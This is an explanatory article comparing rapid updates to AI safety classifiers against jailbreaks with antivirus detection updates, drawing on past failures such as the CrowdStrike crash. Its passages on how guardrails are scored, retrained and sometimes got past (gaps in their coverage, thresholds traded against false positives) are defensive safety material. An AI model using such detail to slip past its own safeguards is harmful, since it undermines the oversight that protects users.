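# Emergency updates to AI guardrails: lessons from antivirus detection updates

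## What detection updates and AI guardrails are, and why both change in a hurry

Antivirus software protects a computer by comparing files and program activity with descriptions of known threats, such as the bytes of a malicious file or a suspicious series of actions. New threats appear every day, so vendors keep sending out new descriptions, called detection updates. Most arrive without the computer's owner noticing, but a few faulty ones have quarantined harmless files or crashed computers.

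Companies that run large language models place a guardrail around the model, a layer that checks requests and answers and blocks, reroutes or flags some of them. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, and a serious one may need a fix within hours. The fix reaches many people quickly, after less testing than its makers would like, and it can disrupt ordinary work. Antivirus vendors have decades of experience with this problem, and makers of guardrails have started to borrow from it.

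### Engine and content

An antivirus product has two parts that change at different speeds. The engine is program code that opens files, watches running programs and checks both against the detection content, which is data describing what to look for. The simplest kind of content is a signature, a fixed pattern that identifies one known threat. When a vendor learns of a new threat, it can usually write new content for the engine customers already have, so they don't need to install a new program.

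CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes this split in detail. The US security company published it after one of its updates crashed Windows machines in July 2024. CrowdStrike's product runs a program called a sensor on each machine. Sensor Content is largely code and ships only with a new version of the sensor. Rapid Response Content is configuration data, a file of fields and values that the sensor fetches from the cloud. The code defines a template with blank fields, and the data fills them in. In February 2024, for example, CrowdStrike released a sensor with a new template for attacks that abuse named pipes, a Windows channel through which programs exchange data. Its engineers filled in that template four times in March and April, each time giving customers' machines something new to look for without changing the code.

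CrowdStrike tested the two parts differently. New sensor code went through unit, integration, performance and stress tests, then went to the company's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. For Rapid Response Content, engineers stress-tested each template once, when it was new. After that, a program called the Content Validator checked each filled-in template before the company sent it out. Only after the crash did CrowdStrike promise to release content gradually and give customers more control over when they received it.

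Detection content is treated differently from software partly because it changes more often. Microsoft's *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment* describes the same division in Defender, the company's own security product. Software and drivers change monthly, after weeks of testing, while detection content can change several times a day, which Microsoft says is too often for a process that takes weeks.

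The other reason is a belief that data is safer than code, because the vendor has already tested the engine and the content only supplies values for it to use. This is true only if the engine can handle whatever content it reads, and CrowdStrike's could not in July 2024. Microsoft addresses the risk by keeping its daily content out of the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. That content still arrives faster than engine updates. With the settings Microsoft recommends for production machines, a new engine is delayed by two days, while customers have three hours to catch a false positive (something harmless that the product treats as harmful) in new detection content.

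### What a safety classifier does

A guardrail can check both the request sent to a model and the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a design built at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. One safety classifier checks the request before the model answers, and another checks the answer as the model writes it. A safety classifier is itself a trained model, often much smaller than the model it guards. It outputs a score that roughly estimates how likely the text is to be harmful. The classifier that checks the answer gives a new score after every token (a word or piece of a word), and the system stops the answer as soon as a score passes a set threshold.

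Some answers look harmless unless they are read with the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the pair with classifiers that read both together. They also reduced the compute needed by working in two stages. The first stage scores all traffic using the guarded model's internal activations, which takes very little compute, and passes about 5.5% of it to a more compute-intensive classifier. For that 5.5%, the final decision is based on a weighted average of the two scores.

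When the classifier blocks a developer's request to Claude Fable 5 (a model from June 2026), the response names a category such as "cyber" or "bio" and usually includes a sentence of explanation, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Refusals and fallback*. Developers can also set up a fallback that sends the blocked request to a less capable model, but if that model is overloaded, the refusal stands.

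The threshold is the simplest thing to adjust. Harmful and harmless requests overlap in their scores, so no threshold separates them cleanly. Lowering it reduces false negatives, the harmful requests that get through, and adds false positives. Suppose that 100,000 requests arrive in an hour and 100 of them are harmful. With invented but plausible numbers, two settings might compare like this:

| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests blocked | Flag rate (share of all requests blocked) |
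|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 80 | 20 | 50 | 0.13% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 5 | 1,000 | 1.1% |

The lower threshold stops 15 more harmful requests and blocks 950 more harmless ones, about 63 for each additional harmful one. At this threshold, the classifier blocks only 1% of harmless requests, but attacks are so rare that more than nine in ten of the requests it blocks are harmless.

Real systems fall at very different points on this scale. An early prototype by Sharma and colleagues, tuned above all for robustness, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. A later version, with new thresholds and many more examples of harmless requests in its training, added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. To set those thresholds, the team tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while staying under fixed limits on false positives. For Fable 5, Anthropic chose to accept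 more false positives. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifier blocks anyway, so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

Retraining is slower than moving a threshold, but it can reduce both missed harmful requests and wrongly blocked harmless ones. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the guardrail of Sangfor, a Chinese security company. On requests framed as role-play, Sangfor's original classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful ones but also blocked 66.9% of the harmless ones. After retraining, it caught 97.7% of the harmful ones and blocked 1.7% of the harmless ones. Changing the threshold alone could not be expected to improve both rates. These figures cover only role-play requests, so they don't show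 how often the guardrail flags traffic overall.

### From the report of an attack to the fix

When an analyst at an antivirus vendor learns of a new attack technique, an engineer describes it in the fields of an existing template. At CrowdStrike, the Content Validator checks the result, the cloud service publishes it as a file, and each sensor writes the file to disk and reads it. The machine can then detect the technique, or block it if the customer has chosen that setting. Several times a day, Microsoft sends new content to its own devices, then to early-access customers, then in stages to everyone else. If the existing engine can express the new pattern, an update can protect users the same day.

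For a guardrail, Ming and colleagues timed each step:

1. Staff confirm the new attack and collect a description and at least 30 examples. This takes about two hours, and it is normally the only human work.
2. Language models write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless, in about five hours. The harmless half teaches the classifier that the new style or topic is not in itself a sign of harm.
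3. An automatic check removes faulty examples and keeps mainly those that the current classifier gets wrong or hesitates over. This takes about three hours.
4. The team's system trains a new classifier in about six hours. The new version qualifies for release if it scores at least 95 out of 100 on the new attack, on a measure that counts both missed harm and false alarms, and loses no more than five points on any earlier one.

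The total is 16 hours, or 24 when the classifier needs an extra round of training. Sangfor's staff used to need 40 to 90 hours for the same job. Over two months the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without further help. The exception was an attack in a language for which it could not write good training data. For users, 16 hours is a best case, because the count starts when staff begin to confirm the attack. It excludes the time before anyone noticed the attack and the final release review.

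CrowdStrike ships its machine-learning models with the sensor, on the slow and heavily tested route, whereas Sangfor's urgent fix is a newly trained model. That model ships as fast as detection content, but its risk is closer to that of an engine change, because retraining can alter verdicts on requests unrelated to the attack. A signature's effects are easier to predict, and guardrails can use signatures too. Cisco, the US networking and security company, writes text signatures as a stopgap until it can update its models.

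Both industries limit the damage of a bad update with the same few techniques. A canary is the small share of machines or traffic that receives an update first, so that engineers can watch for trouble before releasing it more widely. CISA, FBI and ACSC's *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), a guide from US and Australian government agencies, explains that an online service can do this by directing a little of its traffic to the new version. Deployment rings extend this approach by releasing the update to a series of increasingly large groups. Microsoft, for example, releases its monthly Defender updates to beta testers, then a preview group, then the general population, with an optional further delay of 48 hours for critical machines.

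In shadow mode, a new guardrail runs on live traffic and records its verdicts without acting on them. Cunningham and colleagues ran their system this way throughout December 2025 and found that it would have refused 0.05% of requests. Rollback means returning to an earlier version known to work. Designers also have to decide what happens when a guardrail breaks. It can fail open and let everything through, including attacks, or fail closed and block everything, which looks like an outage to customers.

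### The comparison with malware protection

The comparison between guardrails and malware protection comes from *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks*, by Swanda, Chang and colleagues at Cisco (2025). They argue that no known defence stops every novel attack on a language model. Guardrails, like malware protection, can therefore lower risk but cannot promise immunity, and how well they protect people depends on how fast the defender notices a new attack and responds. The aim is to block a technique while few people know it, before anyone can copy it.

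It is hard to dispute that no defence is perfectly robust. Cunningham and colleagues, who built one of the stronger guardrails on record, say the same, and Anthropic considers full robustness "probably impossible" for any model. But Swanda and colleagues' claim that rapid response is the only practical solution seems too strong, because a better guardrail has fewer emergencies to begin with. When Cunningham and colleagues paid testers to attack their systems, the testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries against the older design and one in about 198,000 against the newest. The rate fell by nearly three-quarters, although a rate based on a single find is very uncertain. Speed matters most for attacks that get past a good design. The Cisco paper describes how to organise a fast response but doesn't report how fast Cisco's own was, so Sangfor's timings are the better evidence that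 a fix within a day is feasible.

Guardrails also differ from antivirus products in several ways. Guardrails mostly run on the provider's own servers, while antivirus content runs on millions of machines that the vendor does not control, so a provider can replace a classifier or restore the old one without waiting for anyone's computer to download anything. "Harmful" also has no sharp boundary. A request to find the security holes in a piece of code may come from the programmer who wants to close them or from someone planning a break-in, and the wording can be identical. Anthropic counts such requests as ambiguous, and Fable 5's classifiers block them. Finally, a bad guardrail update seldom causes a visible crash. On Anthropic's platform, a blocked request returns a normal, successful response containing a refusal, so software that monitors for errors doesn't flag it. People notice a crashed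 computer at once, but a classifier could turn away one legitimate request in two hundred for days before anyone connects the complaints.

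## How antivirus updates failed before 2024

Between 2005 and 2023, Trend Micro, Symantec, McAfee, Sophos and Microsoft each released a detection update that damaged customers' computers because of a fault that testing had missed. McAfee's and Symantec's updates removed files that certain versions of Windows need to start. Trend Micro's used all of the processor's capacity, Sophos's disabled the program that should have downloaded the fix, and Microsoft's deleted shortcuts that the company could not fully restore. Guardrail updates can fail in similar ways, though the damage is usually easier to reverse.

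### Configurations that the tests missed

On 21 April 2010 McAfee, a US vendor, released a detection file, DAT 5958, to catch W32/Wecorl.a, malware that attacks Windows system programs. On computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, a large bundle of Microsoft updates, the file also matched svchost.exe, a program that Windows uses to run its services. McAfee's scanner quarantined the program and the computer shut down. The Register's *McAfee false positive bricks enterprise PCs worldwide* (2010) describes machines that then kept restarting without loading Windows.

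McAfee had run its usual tests, and the file had passed. Dark Reading's *Crippling McAfee Virus Update Could Have Long-Term Fallout* quotes the company's explanation to business customers that the test machines did not include XP Service Pack 3 together with version 8.7 of McAfee's scanner. Service Pack 3 was a very common version of Windows, and McAfee publicly blamed the omission on a recent change to its testing environment. *Follow-up* (Jason, 2010) retells a fuller account, which a McAfee engineer gave to an IT administrator whose organisation had thousands of broken computers. In this account, an employee had altered the test environment to match the systems of a government defence customer, and nobody changed it back. The account is second-hand, but it fits both of McAfee's statements.

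McAfee refused to say how many machines it had broken. According to IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*, the company said that less than 0.5 per cent of its business customers were affected, while outsiders guessed that up to 300,000 machines were. The affected customers included some large organisations. A security expert told Dark Reading that one Swedish telephone company had lost 17,000 computers, and eWeek reported that several emergency rooms in Rhode Island were turning away patients without trauma injuries.

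McAfee withdrew the file and released a corrected one the same day, but computers that could not start Windows could not download it. Customers following the instructions in ABC13's *McAfee issues manual fix* had to put a recovery tool on portable media and carry it to each broken machine. The head of a computer forensics company estimated that this took 30 minutes per computer, which comes to 8,500 hours for the Swedish company.

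Symantec, another US vendor, had made a similar mistake three years earlier. In May 2007 its Norton products identified two Windows system files as a trojan called Haxdoor. Virus Bulletin's *Norton FP trashes Chinese systems* (2007) reports that this happened only on the Simplified Chinese edition of Windows XP at certain patch levels. Affected computers kept working until their owners restarted them, and then would not start.

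Estimates of the damage vary widely. Symantec estimated 50,000 unusable computers, according to China Daily's *Symantec declares Chinese compensation offer a success* (2007), while the Xinhua news agency had reported millions. Rising, a Chinese competitor, said that more than 7,000 Norton users had contacted it. Symantec's figure is the most specific, but the company had an interest in a low number.

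Sources also disagree about the speed of the fix. *Compensation possible for faulty Norton update* (Wang, 2007) quotes Symantec's account that it sent a fix after an hour and resolved the issue after three and a half. MCPmag's *The Day Symantec Couldn't Speak Chinese* (2007) reports that the corrected update came about 13 hours after the faulty one. The timing mattered because the correction only helped computers that had not yet restarted. Owners of the others had to copy the missing files back from a Windows installation disc, as iTnews' *Bad Norton update zaps millions of PCs* explains.

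Symantec traced the fault to an automated system that writes signatures. In a statement quoted by the security blog Liquidmatrix, the company said the system had worked well for several years. Engineers then adjusted it to handle encrypted malware, which accidentally changed one definition. In both the McAfee and Symantec cases, the trouble began with a change to the process behind the updates, and the process had earned its good record before that change.

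Some faults appear only when several products run on the same machine. On 11 July 2012, a Symantec signature for detecting suspicious program behaviour began crashing Windows XP machines. *Symantec Explains Why an Antivirus Update Crashed Windows XP Machines* (Prince, 2012) reports that a crash required the signature, the Windows component that caches files, and a certain type of driver used by disk encryption and similar software. Symantec removed the signature the next day and stopped releasing new ones of that type until it had improved its compatibility tests. Better tests help, but no vendor can test every combination. Even a hypothetical set of ten versions of Windows, five versions of the security product and twenty common drivers would produce 1,000 combinations.

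Guardrail updates can fail on untested kinds of requests, much as antivirus updates failed on untested versions of Windows. A classifier that does well on short English questions may block harmless requests in Chinese, or the long mixtures of code and instructions that software agents send. Retraining makes this hard to rule out, as Swanda and colleagues warn. Sangfor's automated process, in which language models write the training examples, closely resembles Symantec's signature system. Changing how those models write may affect every classifier that the process trains afterwards.

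### An update that overloaded the processor

Trend Micro, based in Tokyo, released detection file 2.594.00 on Saturday 23 April 2005. According to the company's notice (Trend Micro, 2005), the file was available from 7:33 to 9:02 a.m. Tokyo time, and a replacement followed at 10:51. Virus Bulletin's *2.594.00 is not the magic number* (2005) gives the company's estimate of 300,000 to 350,000 downloads, or more than 3,000 a minute.

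The file was supposed to improve detection of Rbot, a large family of worms. It also added support for scanning inside Windows programs compressed and encrypted with a tool called UltraProtect. According to Computerworld, unpacking certain files on Windows XP with Service Pack 2 sent the scanner into a loop that used nearly all the processor's time. Computers stalled or crashed, and a Japanese railway company and two national newspapers reportedly had network problems. The file counted as detection content, but it made the engine do something new. Treating it as mere data hid that risk, as also happened with the update that caused CrowdStrike's crash in 2024.

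The download count doesn't show how many computers broke, because only some configurations were vulnerable and a company might download the file once and distribute it to every desk. Tech Monitor reported that Trend Micro did not know how many users it had affected. *Trend Micro Antivirus Update Slows PCs* (Kallender, 2005) reports that the company had received 311,900 calls from Japan alone by Monday afternoon, which gives some idea of the scale. Computerworld later reported that helping customers cost about one billion yen.

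Trend Micro said that the replacement file would fix any computer that downloaded it, but a computer with no processor time to spare could have trouble downloading it. The instructions in *Fix for PC-cillin/OfficeScan 99% CPU bug* therefore began with a restart in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows. The user then deleted the faulty file, restarted normally and downloaded the new one. These steps took some knowledge, but unlike McAfee's and Symantec's customers, these users had not lost any part of Windows.

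Haste caused this failure more directly than any of the others. A spokesperson told Kallender that staff at the company's laboratory in Manila had left out part of a test. Trend Micro's managing director in Australia told Computerworld that the testing was "a game of speed" and that one test had gone too fast. Another spokesperson told Tech Monitor that the company needed a better balance between fast and stable updates. A vendor has little time to correct such a mistake. Trend Micro withdrew the file quickly, after 89 minutes, but it had already been downloaded hundreds of thousands of times.

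A guardrail can overload too, even if all its verdicts are correct. For example, an urgent update might make the first stage of Cunningham and colleagues' system send 11% of traffic to the second stage instead of 5.5%. The second stage, which uses more compute, would then have twice the work, although it might block hardly any more requests than before. If the provider has no spare capacity, requests queue and some time out, and the guardrail then fails open or fails closed, depending on its design. A test that only scores verdicts on stored examples would miss this problem because it doesn't measure performance under full traffic.

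### A repair that could not arrive

On 19 September 2012, the British vendor Sophos released a faulty signature that reported a non-existent threat, "Shh/Updater-B", in many harmless programs with an updating function. *Sophos antivirus false-positive SHH/Updater-B*, an administrator's account on MySysAdminTips, reports that the signature flagged the updaters for Adobe Reader, Foxit Reader and Sophos's own product.

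Sophos released a correction at 21:32 UTC the same day, according to a company notice reprinted as *Sophos False Positive Warning* (2012). But on many computers the product had already quarantined or deleted the program that would have downloaded it. A reader told The Register (2012) that a home user could fix this by switching off the scanner, updating, and switching it on again. This was much more work for an organisation with hundreds of computers. Eight weeks later, on 16 November, Toronto Metropolitan University's *Update to the Sophos Anti-Virus issue* (2012) still listed signs to help staff recognise a computer that had not recovered.

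The total number of affected machines is unclear, but some of the damage went well beyond the antivirus product. An employee of a medical facility told the SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects reports of security problems, that Sophos had deleted updaters from hundreds of the facility's computers. One deleted file belonged to the patient records software, which then crashed whenever anyone opened it. Sophos later warned, in a notice reprinted on a technology forum of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, that some programs might appear to work but fail to update in future. It offered a tool for finding them and promised an analysis of the cause. In its first notice, Sophos had blamed the faulty signature without explaining how it got through testing.

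Some Sophos customers used Live Protection, which checks files against an online database. Sophos could stop their false alarms without a download by marking the harmless files as clean in the database, but this did not restore files that the product had removed. In 2010, many McAfee customers used a central management tool to distribute updates. *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* (Bruneau, 2010) reports that this tool seemed to have spread the bad file faster. The tool could not undo the damage because the broken computers had lost their network connection. McAfee's engineer told Jason that the company had no quick way to recall a file once copies were on many different servers.

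Guardrails on the provider's servers are much less exposed to this kind of failure than those that run on customers' machines. But a provider can still have trouble repairing a guardrail if its repair tools sit behind it. For example, if the language models that write Sangfor's harmful training examples were behind a guardrail that had become too strict, the guardrail would block the examples needed to retrain it. An engineer who pasted wrongly blocked requests into an AI assistant to find out what they had in common could be blocked in the same way. Providers can avoid this by giving the repair team a separate route to the models, but they have to set it up before the emergency.

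### Automatic actions that could not be undone

On 13 January 2023, an update to Microsoft Defender caused a rule against malicious macros, which are small programs embedded in Office documents, to match Windows shortcuts. Defender then deleted these shortcuts, the files behind the icons that open programs from the Start menu and taskbar. The programs were still installed, but many people could no longer open them in the usual way. *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023), Microsoft's account of the incident, states that the fault affected only customers who had set this rule to block.

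The problem began at 8:51 UTC, and four versions of the detection content contained the fault, according to a copy of Microsoft's incident notice on the status page of AppRiver (2023), a reseller. Microsoft does not seem to have published a count of affected machines. On 14 January it released scripts that could recreate shortcuts for many, but not all, of the affected applications. ITPro's *Microsoft releases scripts to restore shortcuts deleted in faulty Windows Defender update* reports that some administrators had trouble with these scripts and wrote their own. Microsoft was still updating its notice a week after the incident.

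What a product does after a detection affects how much can be recovered if the detection was wrong. A script can rebuild shortcuts to popular programs, which are normally in predictable places, but not shortcuts to the folders or web pages that a particular employee had put on the desktop. If Defender had quarantined the shortcuts instead of deleting them, the company could have restored them all.

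An earlier McAfee failure allows a more direct comparison, because the same false detection had different effects depending on a customer's settings. In 2006, a file called DAT 4715 identified many legitimate programs as a virus. SANS Internet Storm Center's *McAfee 4715 DAT False Positive Deletion Reports Follow-up* includes a report that it flagged programs on an original Microsoft Office disc. McAfee supplied a recovery tool for customers whose scanners had quarantined the programs. According to eWeek's *McAfee Gaffe Causes Chaos*, a spokesperson said the company was still looking into whether it could make an "Undelete" tool for customers whose scanners had deleted them.

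When a guardrail wrongly blocks a request, the user can usually resend it after the provider fixes the fault. Other automatic actions are harder to reverse. If a provider suspends accounts after repeated violations, a bad update could lock out people who did nothing wrong, and fixing the classifier would not by itself restore their accounts. A software agent that loses access to its model halfway through moving a company's records may leave some in the old system and some in the new, and resending the request will not necessarily fix this. An urgent update is therefore safer if it initially blocks requests without also triggering penalties.

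### How often updates fail

These cases don't show how often detection updates fail, because harmless updates don't make the news. Vendors released thousands of other updates in the same years, and most customers never noticed them. The list also leaves out smaller failures, since a false alarm on an obscure program may annoy a few hundred people without the press reporting it.

The rate of serious failures can be estimated roughly from McAfee's file numbers. If the company numbered its files in sequence, it released 1,243 more after DAT 4715, up to and including DAT 5958. Jason, who describes the releases as almost daily, remembered only one such disaster in about four years. IEEE Spectrum mentions another false positive at McAfee in 2008. The rate is about one in 600 if that one counts as serious, and about one in 1,250 if it doesn't. At one in 1,000, a vendor that sent three updates a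 day would have a serious failure about once a year.

That estimate may be too high for the industry, because it comes from a vendor that is on the list for its failures, and the count ends with one of them. It may also be too low for emergency updates, because nearly all of the 1,243 files were routine. Trend Micro's experience suggests that rushed updates fail more often, but no vendor in these cases said how many updates it had rushed.

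Independent laboratories measure false alarms. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian testing organisation, runs security products on a large set of clean files and counts how many each product wrongly flags. Its *False Alarm Test September 2017* (2017) acknowledges that no test can be definitive because nobody has a complete collection of legitimate files. Such tests are useful for comparing products, but they can't predict the next serious failure. They examine a product at one point in time, and Trend Micro's faulty file was available for only an hour and a half. The number of false alarms also matters less than which files are flagged, since one false alarm on svchost.exe can disable a hospital's computers, while twenty on little-used programs may go almost unnoticed.

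Guardrail testers face the same limit, since no collection of harmless requests is complete either. Unlike Trend Micro, the provider of a hosted model can count exactly how many more requests it blocks after an update, but it can't tell from the count alone how many of those requests were harmless.

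## The CrowdStrike crash of July 2024 and the rules that followed

On 19 July 2024 a routine detection update from CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers because one part of the company's product expected 21 pieces of information and another part supplied 20. The mismatch had been on customers' machines since February, and several checks had missed it. CrowdStrike sent the update that exposed it to every customer at once. The company has since begun to release detection content in stages, and government agencies and Microsoft have pressed other vendors to do the same.

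### Twenty values for twenty-one fields

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to the named-pipe template the company added to its sensor in February. A definitions file listed 21 fields for this template, but the sensor's code collected only 20 values from the machine to compare with them.

The mismatch did no harm as long as the last field held a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything. If every value would match, the sensor has no need to look one up, so it never tried to read the value that was missing. Until July, the last field held a wildcard every time:

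- During development, CrowdStrike ran 12 fixed automated test cases. Staff chose the content for these tests by hand and put a wildcard in the 21st field throughout.
- In March 2024 the company stress-tested the template with content that matched any possible value, to look for bad effects on the rest of the system.
- The four releases in March and April also had a wildcard there, and all four worked.

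The Content Validator missed the problem before release because it compared new content with the definitions file and not with the sensor itself, so content that used all 21 fields looked correct. CrowdStrike also didn't test the new content on a computer, which it did only with the first content written for each template. A single test computer would probably have crashed and revealed the fault.

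On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more filled-in templates for named pipes, one of which had a specific pattern in the 21st field. The next time Windows notified the sensor about a named pipe, the sensor tried to fetch the 21st value from a list of 20. It read the memory just past the end of the list and treated what it found there as the address of some text. The code checked that the address was not zero, the usual sign of a missing value, but the leftover data was neither zero nor the address of any valid memory. When the sensor tried to read from that address, Windows crashed.

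The whole machine crashed, not just the sensor, because part of the sensor is a driver that runs in the kernel. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) confirms the invalid read from customers' crash reports and explains why security vendors accept this risk. A kernel driver can monitor the entire system, start before most malware does, and is harder to switch off, even for an attacker with administrator rights. But the vendor has to test it very thoroughly, because it can't fail and restart like a normal application.

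SecurityWeek pointed out that Microsoft had evaluated and signed the driver before the crash. CrowdStrike ran the certification tests with its newest content, but the 19 July content did not exist yet. Once the driver was certified, CrowdStrike could change its behaviour several times a day by sending new content, without getting a new certificate.

Guardrail makers can repeat the validator's mistake. Suppose a provider uses one language model to write both the training examples for a new jailbreak and the examples that test the retrained classifier. If that model writes the jailbreak only in English while attackers also use Korean, the classifier may score well on the test and still miss half the attacks. Testing on a few real attacks might reveal the gap, but adding more examples from the same model won't.

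### Why the file reached everyone, and why withdrawal came too late

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file affected 8.5 million devices, an average of more than 100,000 a minute. Trend Micro's faulty file of 2005 was available for slightly longer but had less than a twentieth as many downloads. A modern cloud service can deliver a file to almost every connected customer before anyone understands the first complaints.

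CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor gradually, but it treated detection content as configuration data and wanted it to reach customers quickly. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), the company updated such files several times a day and had used this design since the product began. In this case its engineers also relied on the March stress test, the validator and the four earlier releases. The stress test and the earlier releases used content with a wildcard in the last field, and the validator checked content against the wrong reference.

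CrowdStrike let customers stay one or two versions behind on the sensor, but not on content updates. Customers who did so with sensor version 7.11 or later received the July content as early as everyone else, though some may have expected to get it later.

CrowdStrike described the release as part of its regular operations, so there was no emergency, which would have been a better reason to skip the stages. The new content concerned named pipes that attackers had recently begun to use with common tools for controlling hijacked computers, so it was somewhat urgent, but no more so than many other updates. Vendors can stage frequent updates too. Microsoft stages Defender's content as well as its code, and SentinelOne, a competitor of CrowdStrike, said in September 2024 that it had followed such practices for years.

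Withdrawing the file protected computers that were switched off or offline during the 78 minutes. It did little for those that had already crashed, because the file was on their disks and the driver loads early when Windows starts. After a restart, the sensor could read the same file and crash the machine again before the corrected version arrived. BornCity's *Microsoft's analysis of the CrowdStrike incident and recommendations* describes administrators who restarted machines up to 15 times, hoping the corrected file would download before the next crash. Otherwise, as GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* explains, someone had to start each computer in safe mode and delete the file. Computers with BitLocker, the Windows disk encryption, could also require a recovery key, which the person doing the repair did not always have.

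McAfee's customers had been in the same position in 2010. An AI provider can restore a guardrail on its own servers without relying on customers' computers, but those servers also read configuration files, such as lists of thresholds and text signatures. A file that crashes the program reading it could stop every server that loads it, and each server would crash again at every restart unless it had kept the previous file.

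### What the crash cost

Microsoft estimates that the faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, less than one per cent of the total. Crash reports cannot confirm this estimate, because Microsoft collects only a sample of them, and only from customers who agree to share. The damage was still large because CrowdStrike's customers include many companies and public bodies that run essential services. Geller, a reporter at Cybersecurity Dive, puts the damage at billions of dollars.

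CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again by the afternoon of 29 July, ten days after the crash. The number of sensors online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the remaining gap may be ordinary variation. However, the percentage includes sensors on machines that never crashed, and it doesn't show how quickly the crashed machines recovered.

The most detailed measurements come from hospitals. For *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, published in JAMA Network Open in July 2025, a team led by researchers at the University of California San Diego scanned internet addresses belonging to US hospitals before, during and after the crash. Services at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, about a third, went offline. The team counted 1,098 such services and sorted them by use:

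| Type of service | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Facing patients | 239 | Fetal monitoring, medical images, health records |
| Needed for operations | 169 | Staff schedules, networked printers |
| Research | 58 | Databases for clinical trials |
| Not relevant or unknown | 631 | Donation pages, test systems |

The median downtime was 5.1 hours. The scans ran two and a half hours apart, so this figure is approximate.

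CrowdStrike called the study "junk science", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CrowdStrike crash disrupted digital services at 750+ US hospitals*. The company objected that the researchers had not checked whether the affected systems ran Windows or CrowdStrike's product, and that a separate Microsoft cloud failure had happened at about the same time. This is a fair objection to blaming CrowdStrike for any particular outage on the list, and the researchers claim only an association. But their method also misses many failures, because scans from outside have difficulty detecting services behind a firewall and would not normally pick up a crashed computer on a ward. Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage* reports that 45,000 computers crashed at this one Massachusetts health system. Its staff wrote on paper and later had to update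 the electronic records.

The count of 759 hospitals is therefore a rough measure of how far the disruption spread, with errors in both directions. The researchers didn't measure whether any patients were harmed.

### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike's analysis of 6 August 2024 lists six findings and a remedy for each:

| What went wrong | Remedy | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody compared the number of fields with the number of values | The tool that builds the sensor compares them | In use from 27 July |
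| The sensor read past the end of the list | The sensor checks the length of the list first and supplies all 21 values | Due on existing sensors by 9 August |
| The tests always had a wildcard in the last field | Automated tests try a specific pattern in every field | Done by 6 August |
| The validator relied on the definitions file | The validator rejects content that uses more fields than the sensor supplies | Due by 19 August |
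| CrowdStrike fully tested only the first content for each template | CrowdStrike tests all new content | Done by 6 August |
| Content went to everyone at once | Canary first, then successively larger rings | Done by 6 August |

The first four remedies deal with this fault and others like it. Testing all new content and releasing it in stages can also catch faults nobody has anticipated. After each stage, CrowdStrike waits and collects data on crashes, slow machines and sudden increases in false positives before it moves on. If CrowdStrike had sent the July file to a canary group of 1% first and stopped there, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

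CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes further changes. The sensor can now detect repeated crashes and switch the machine into safe mode without human help. This addresses the problem that made the withdrawal so ineffective, provided that the part of the sensor that detects the crashes still works. Customers can set separate schedules for test systems, ordinary workstations and critical machines, or keep a group of machines on a particular version of the content. A new laboratory tests thousands of combinations of operating systems, hardware and other companies' software.

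### What governments and Microsoft asked of other vendors

The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2024) announced the joint guide *Safe Software Deployment* on 24 October 2024. The guide's Australian co-author, ACSC (2024), mentioned the CrowdStrike outage when introducing it. CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Google contributed to the guide.

CISA, FBI and ACSC want "all code and configuration changes" to go through the same phases, from planning and testing to a canary release and a controlled rollout. That includes detection content, which CrowdStrike had exempted. They also advise companies to consider likely failures before writing any code and to be able to halt a rollout automatically. Written instructions should set the error rate at which staff must act, and a senior business leader should approve those instructions at least once a year. Companies should investigate near misses as thoroughly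 as real incidents, since they can learn as much from a fault caught in a canary release as from one that reaches everybody.

The voluntary guide sets no minimum canary size or waiting time between stages. The agencies leave both to each company because the right numbers depend on how varied its customers' machines are and how much risk those customers will accept. A vendor could follow the guide and still run its canary for only five minutes, which is too short to notice many kinds of fault. The guide explicitly covers cloud services, so the provider of a hosted AI model could apply it to guardrail updates with few changes.

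Microsoft had more power to insist, because security vendors need its cooperation to work well on Windows. In September 2024 it invited them and government officials to a meeting, which Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) describes as a discussion rather than a decision-making meeting. In 2025 Microsoft set firm requirements through the Microsoft Virus Initiative, its partnership programme for antivirus makers. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), members must release updates gradually, use deployment rings, monitor the results and test their incident response procedures.

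In CRN's *Microsoft OS Security CVP Weston Is Working With Competitors*, David Weston, who leads operating system security at Microsoft, says that rings guard against "false assumptions" about such things as hardware and location. The wrong count of fields was also a false assumption, but it affected every machine with a recent sensor, so it would have appeared in any ring. In CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*, Weston says that a vendor that can't meet the requirements can't be a partner and loses access to the systems that partners use.

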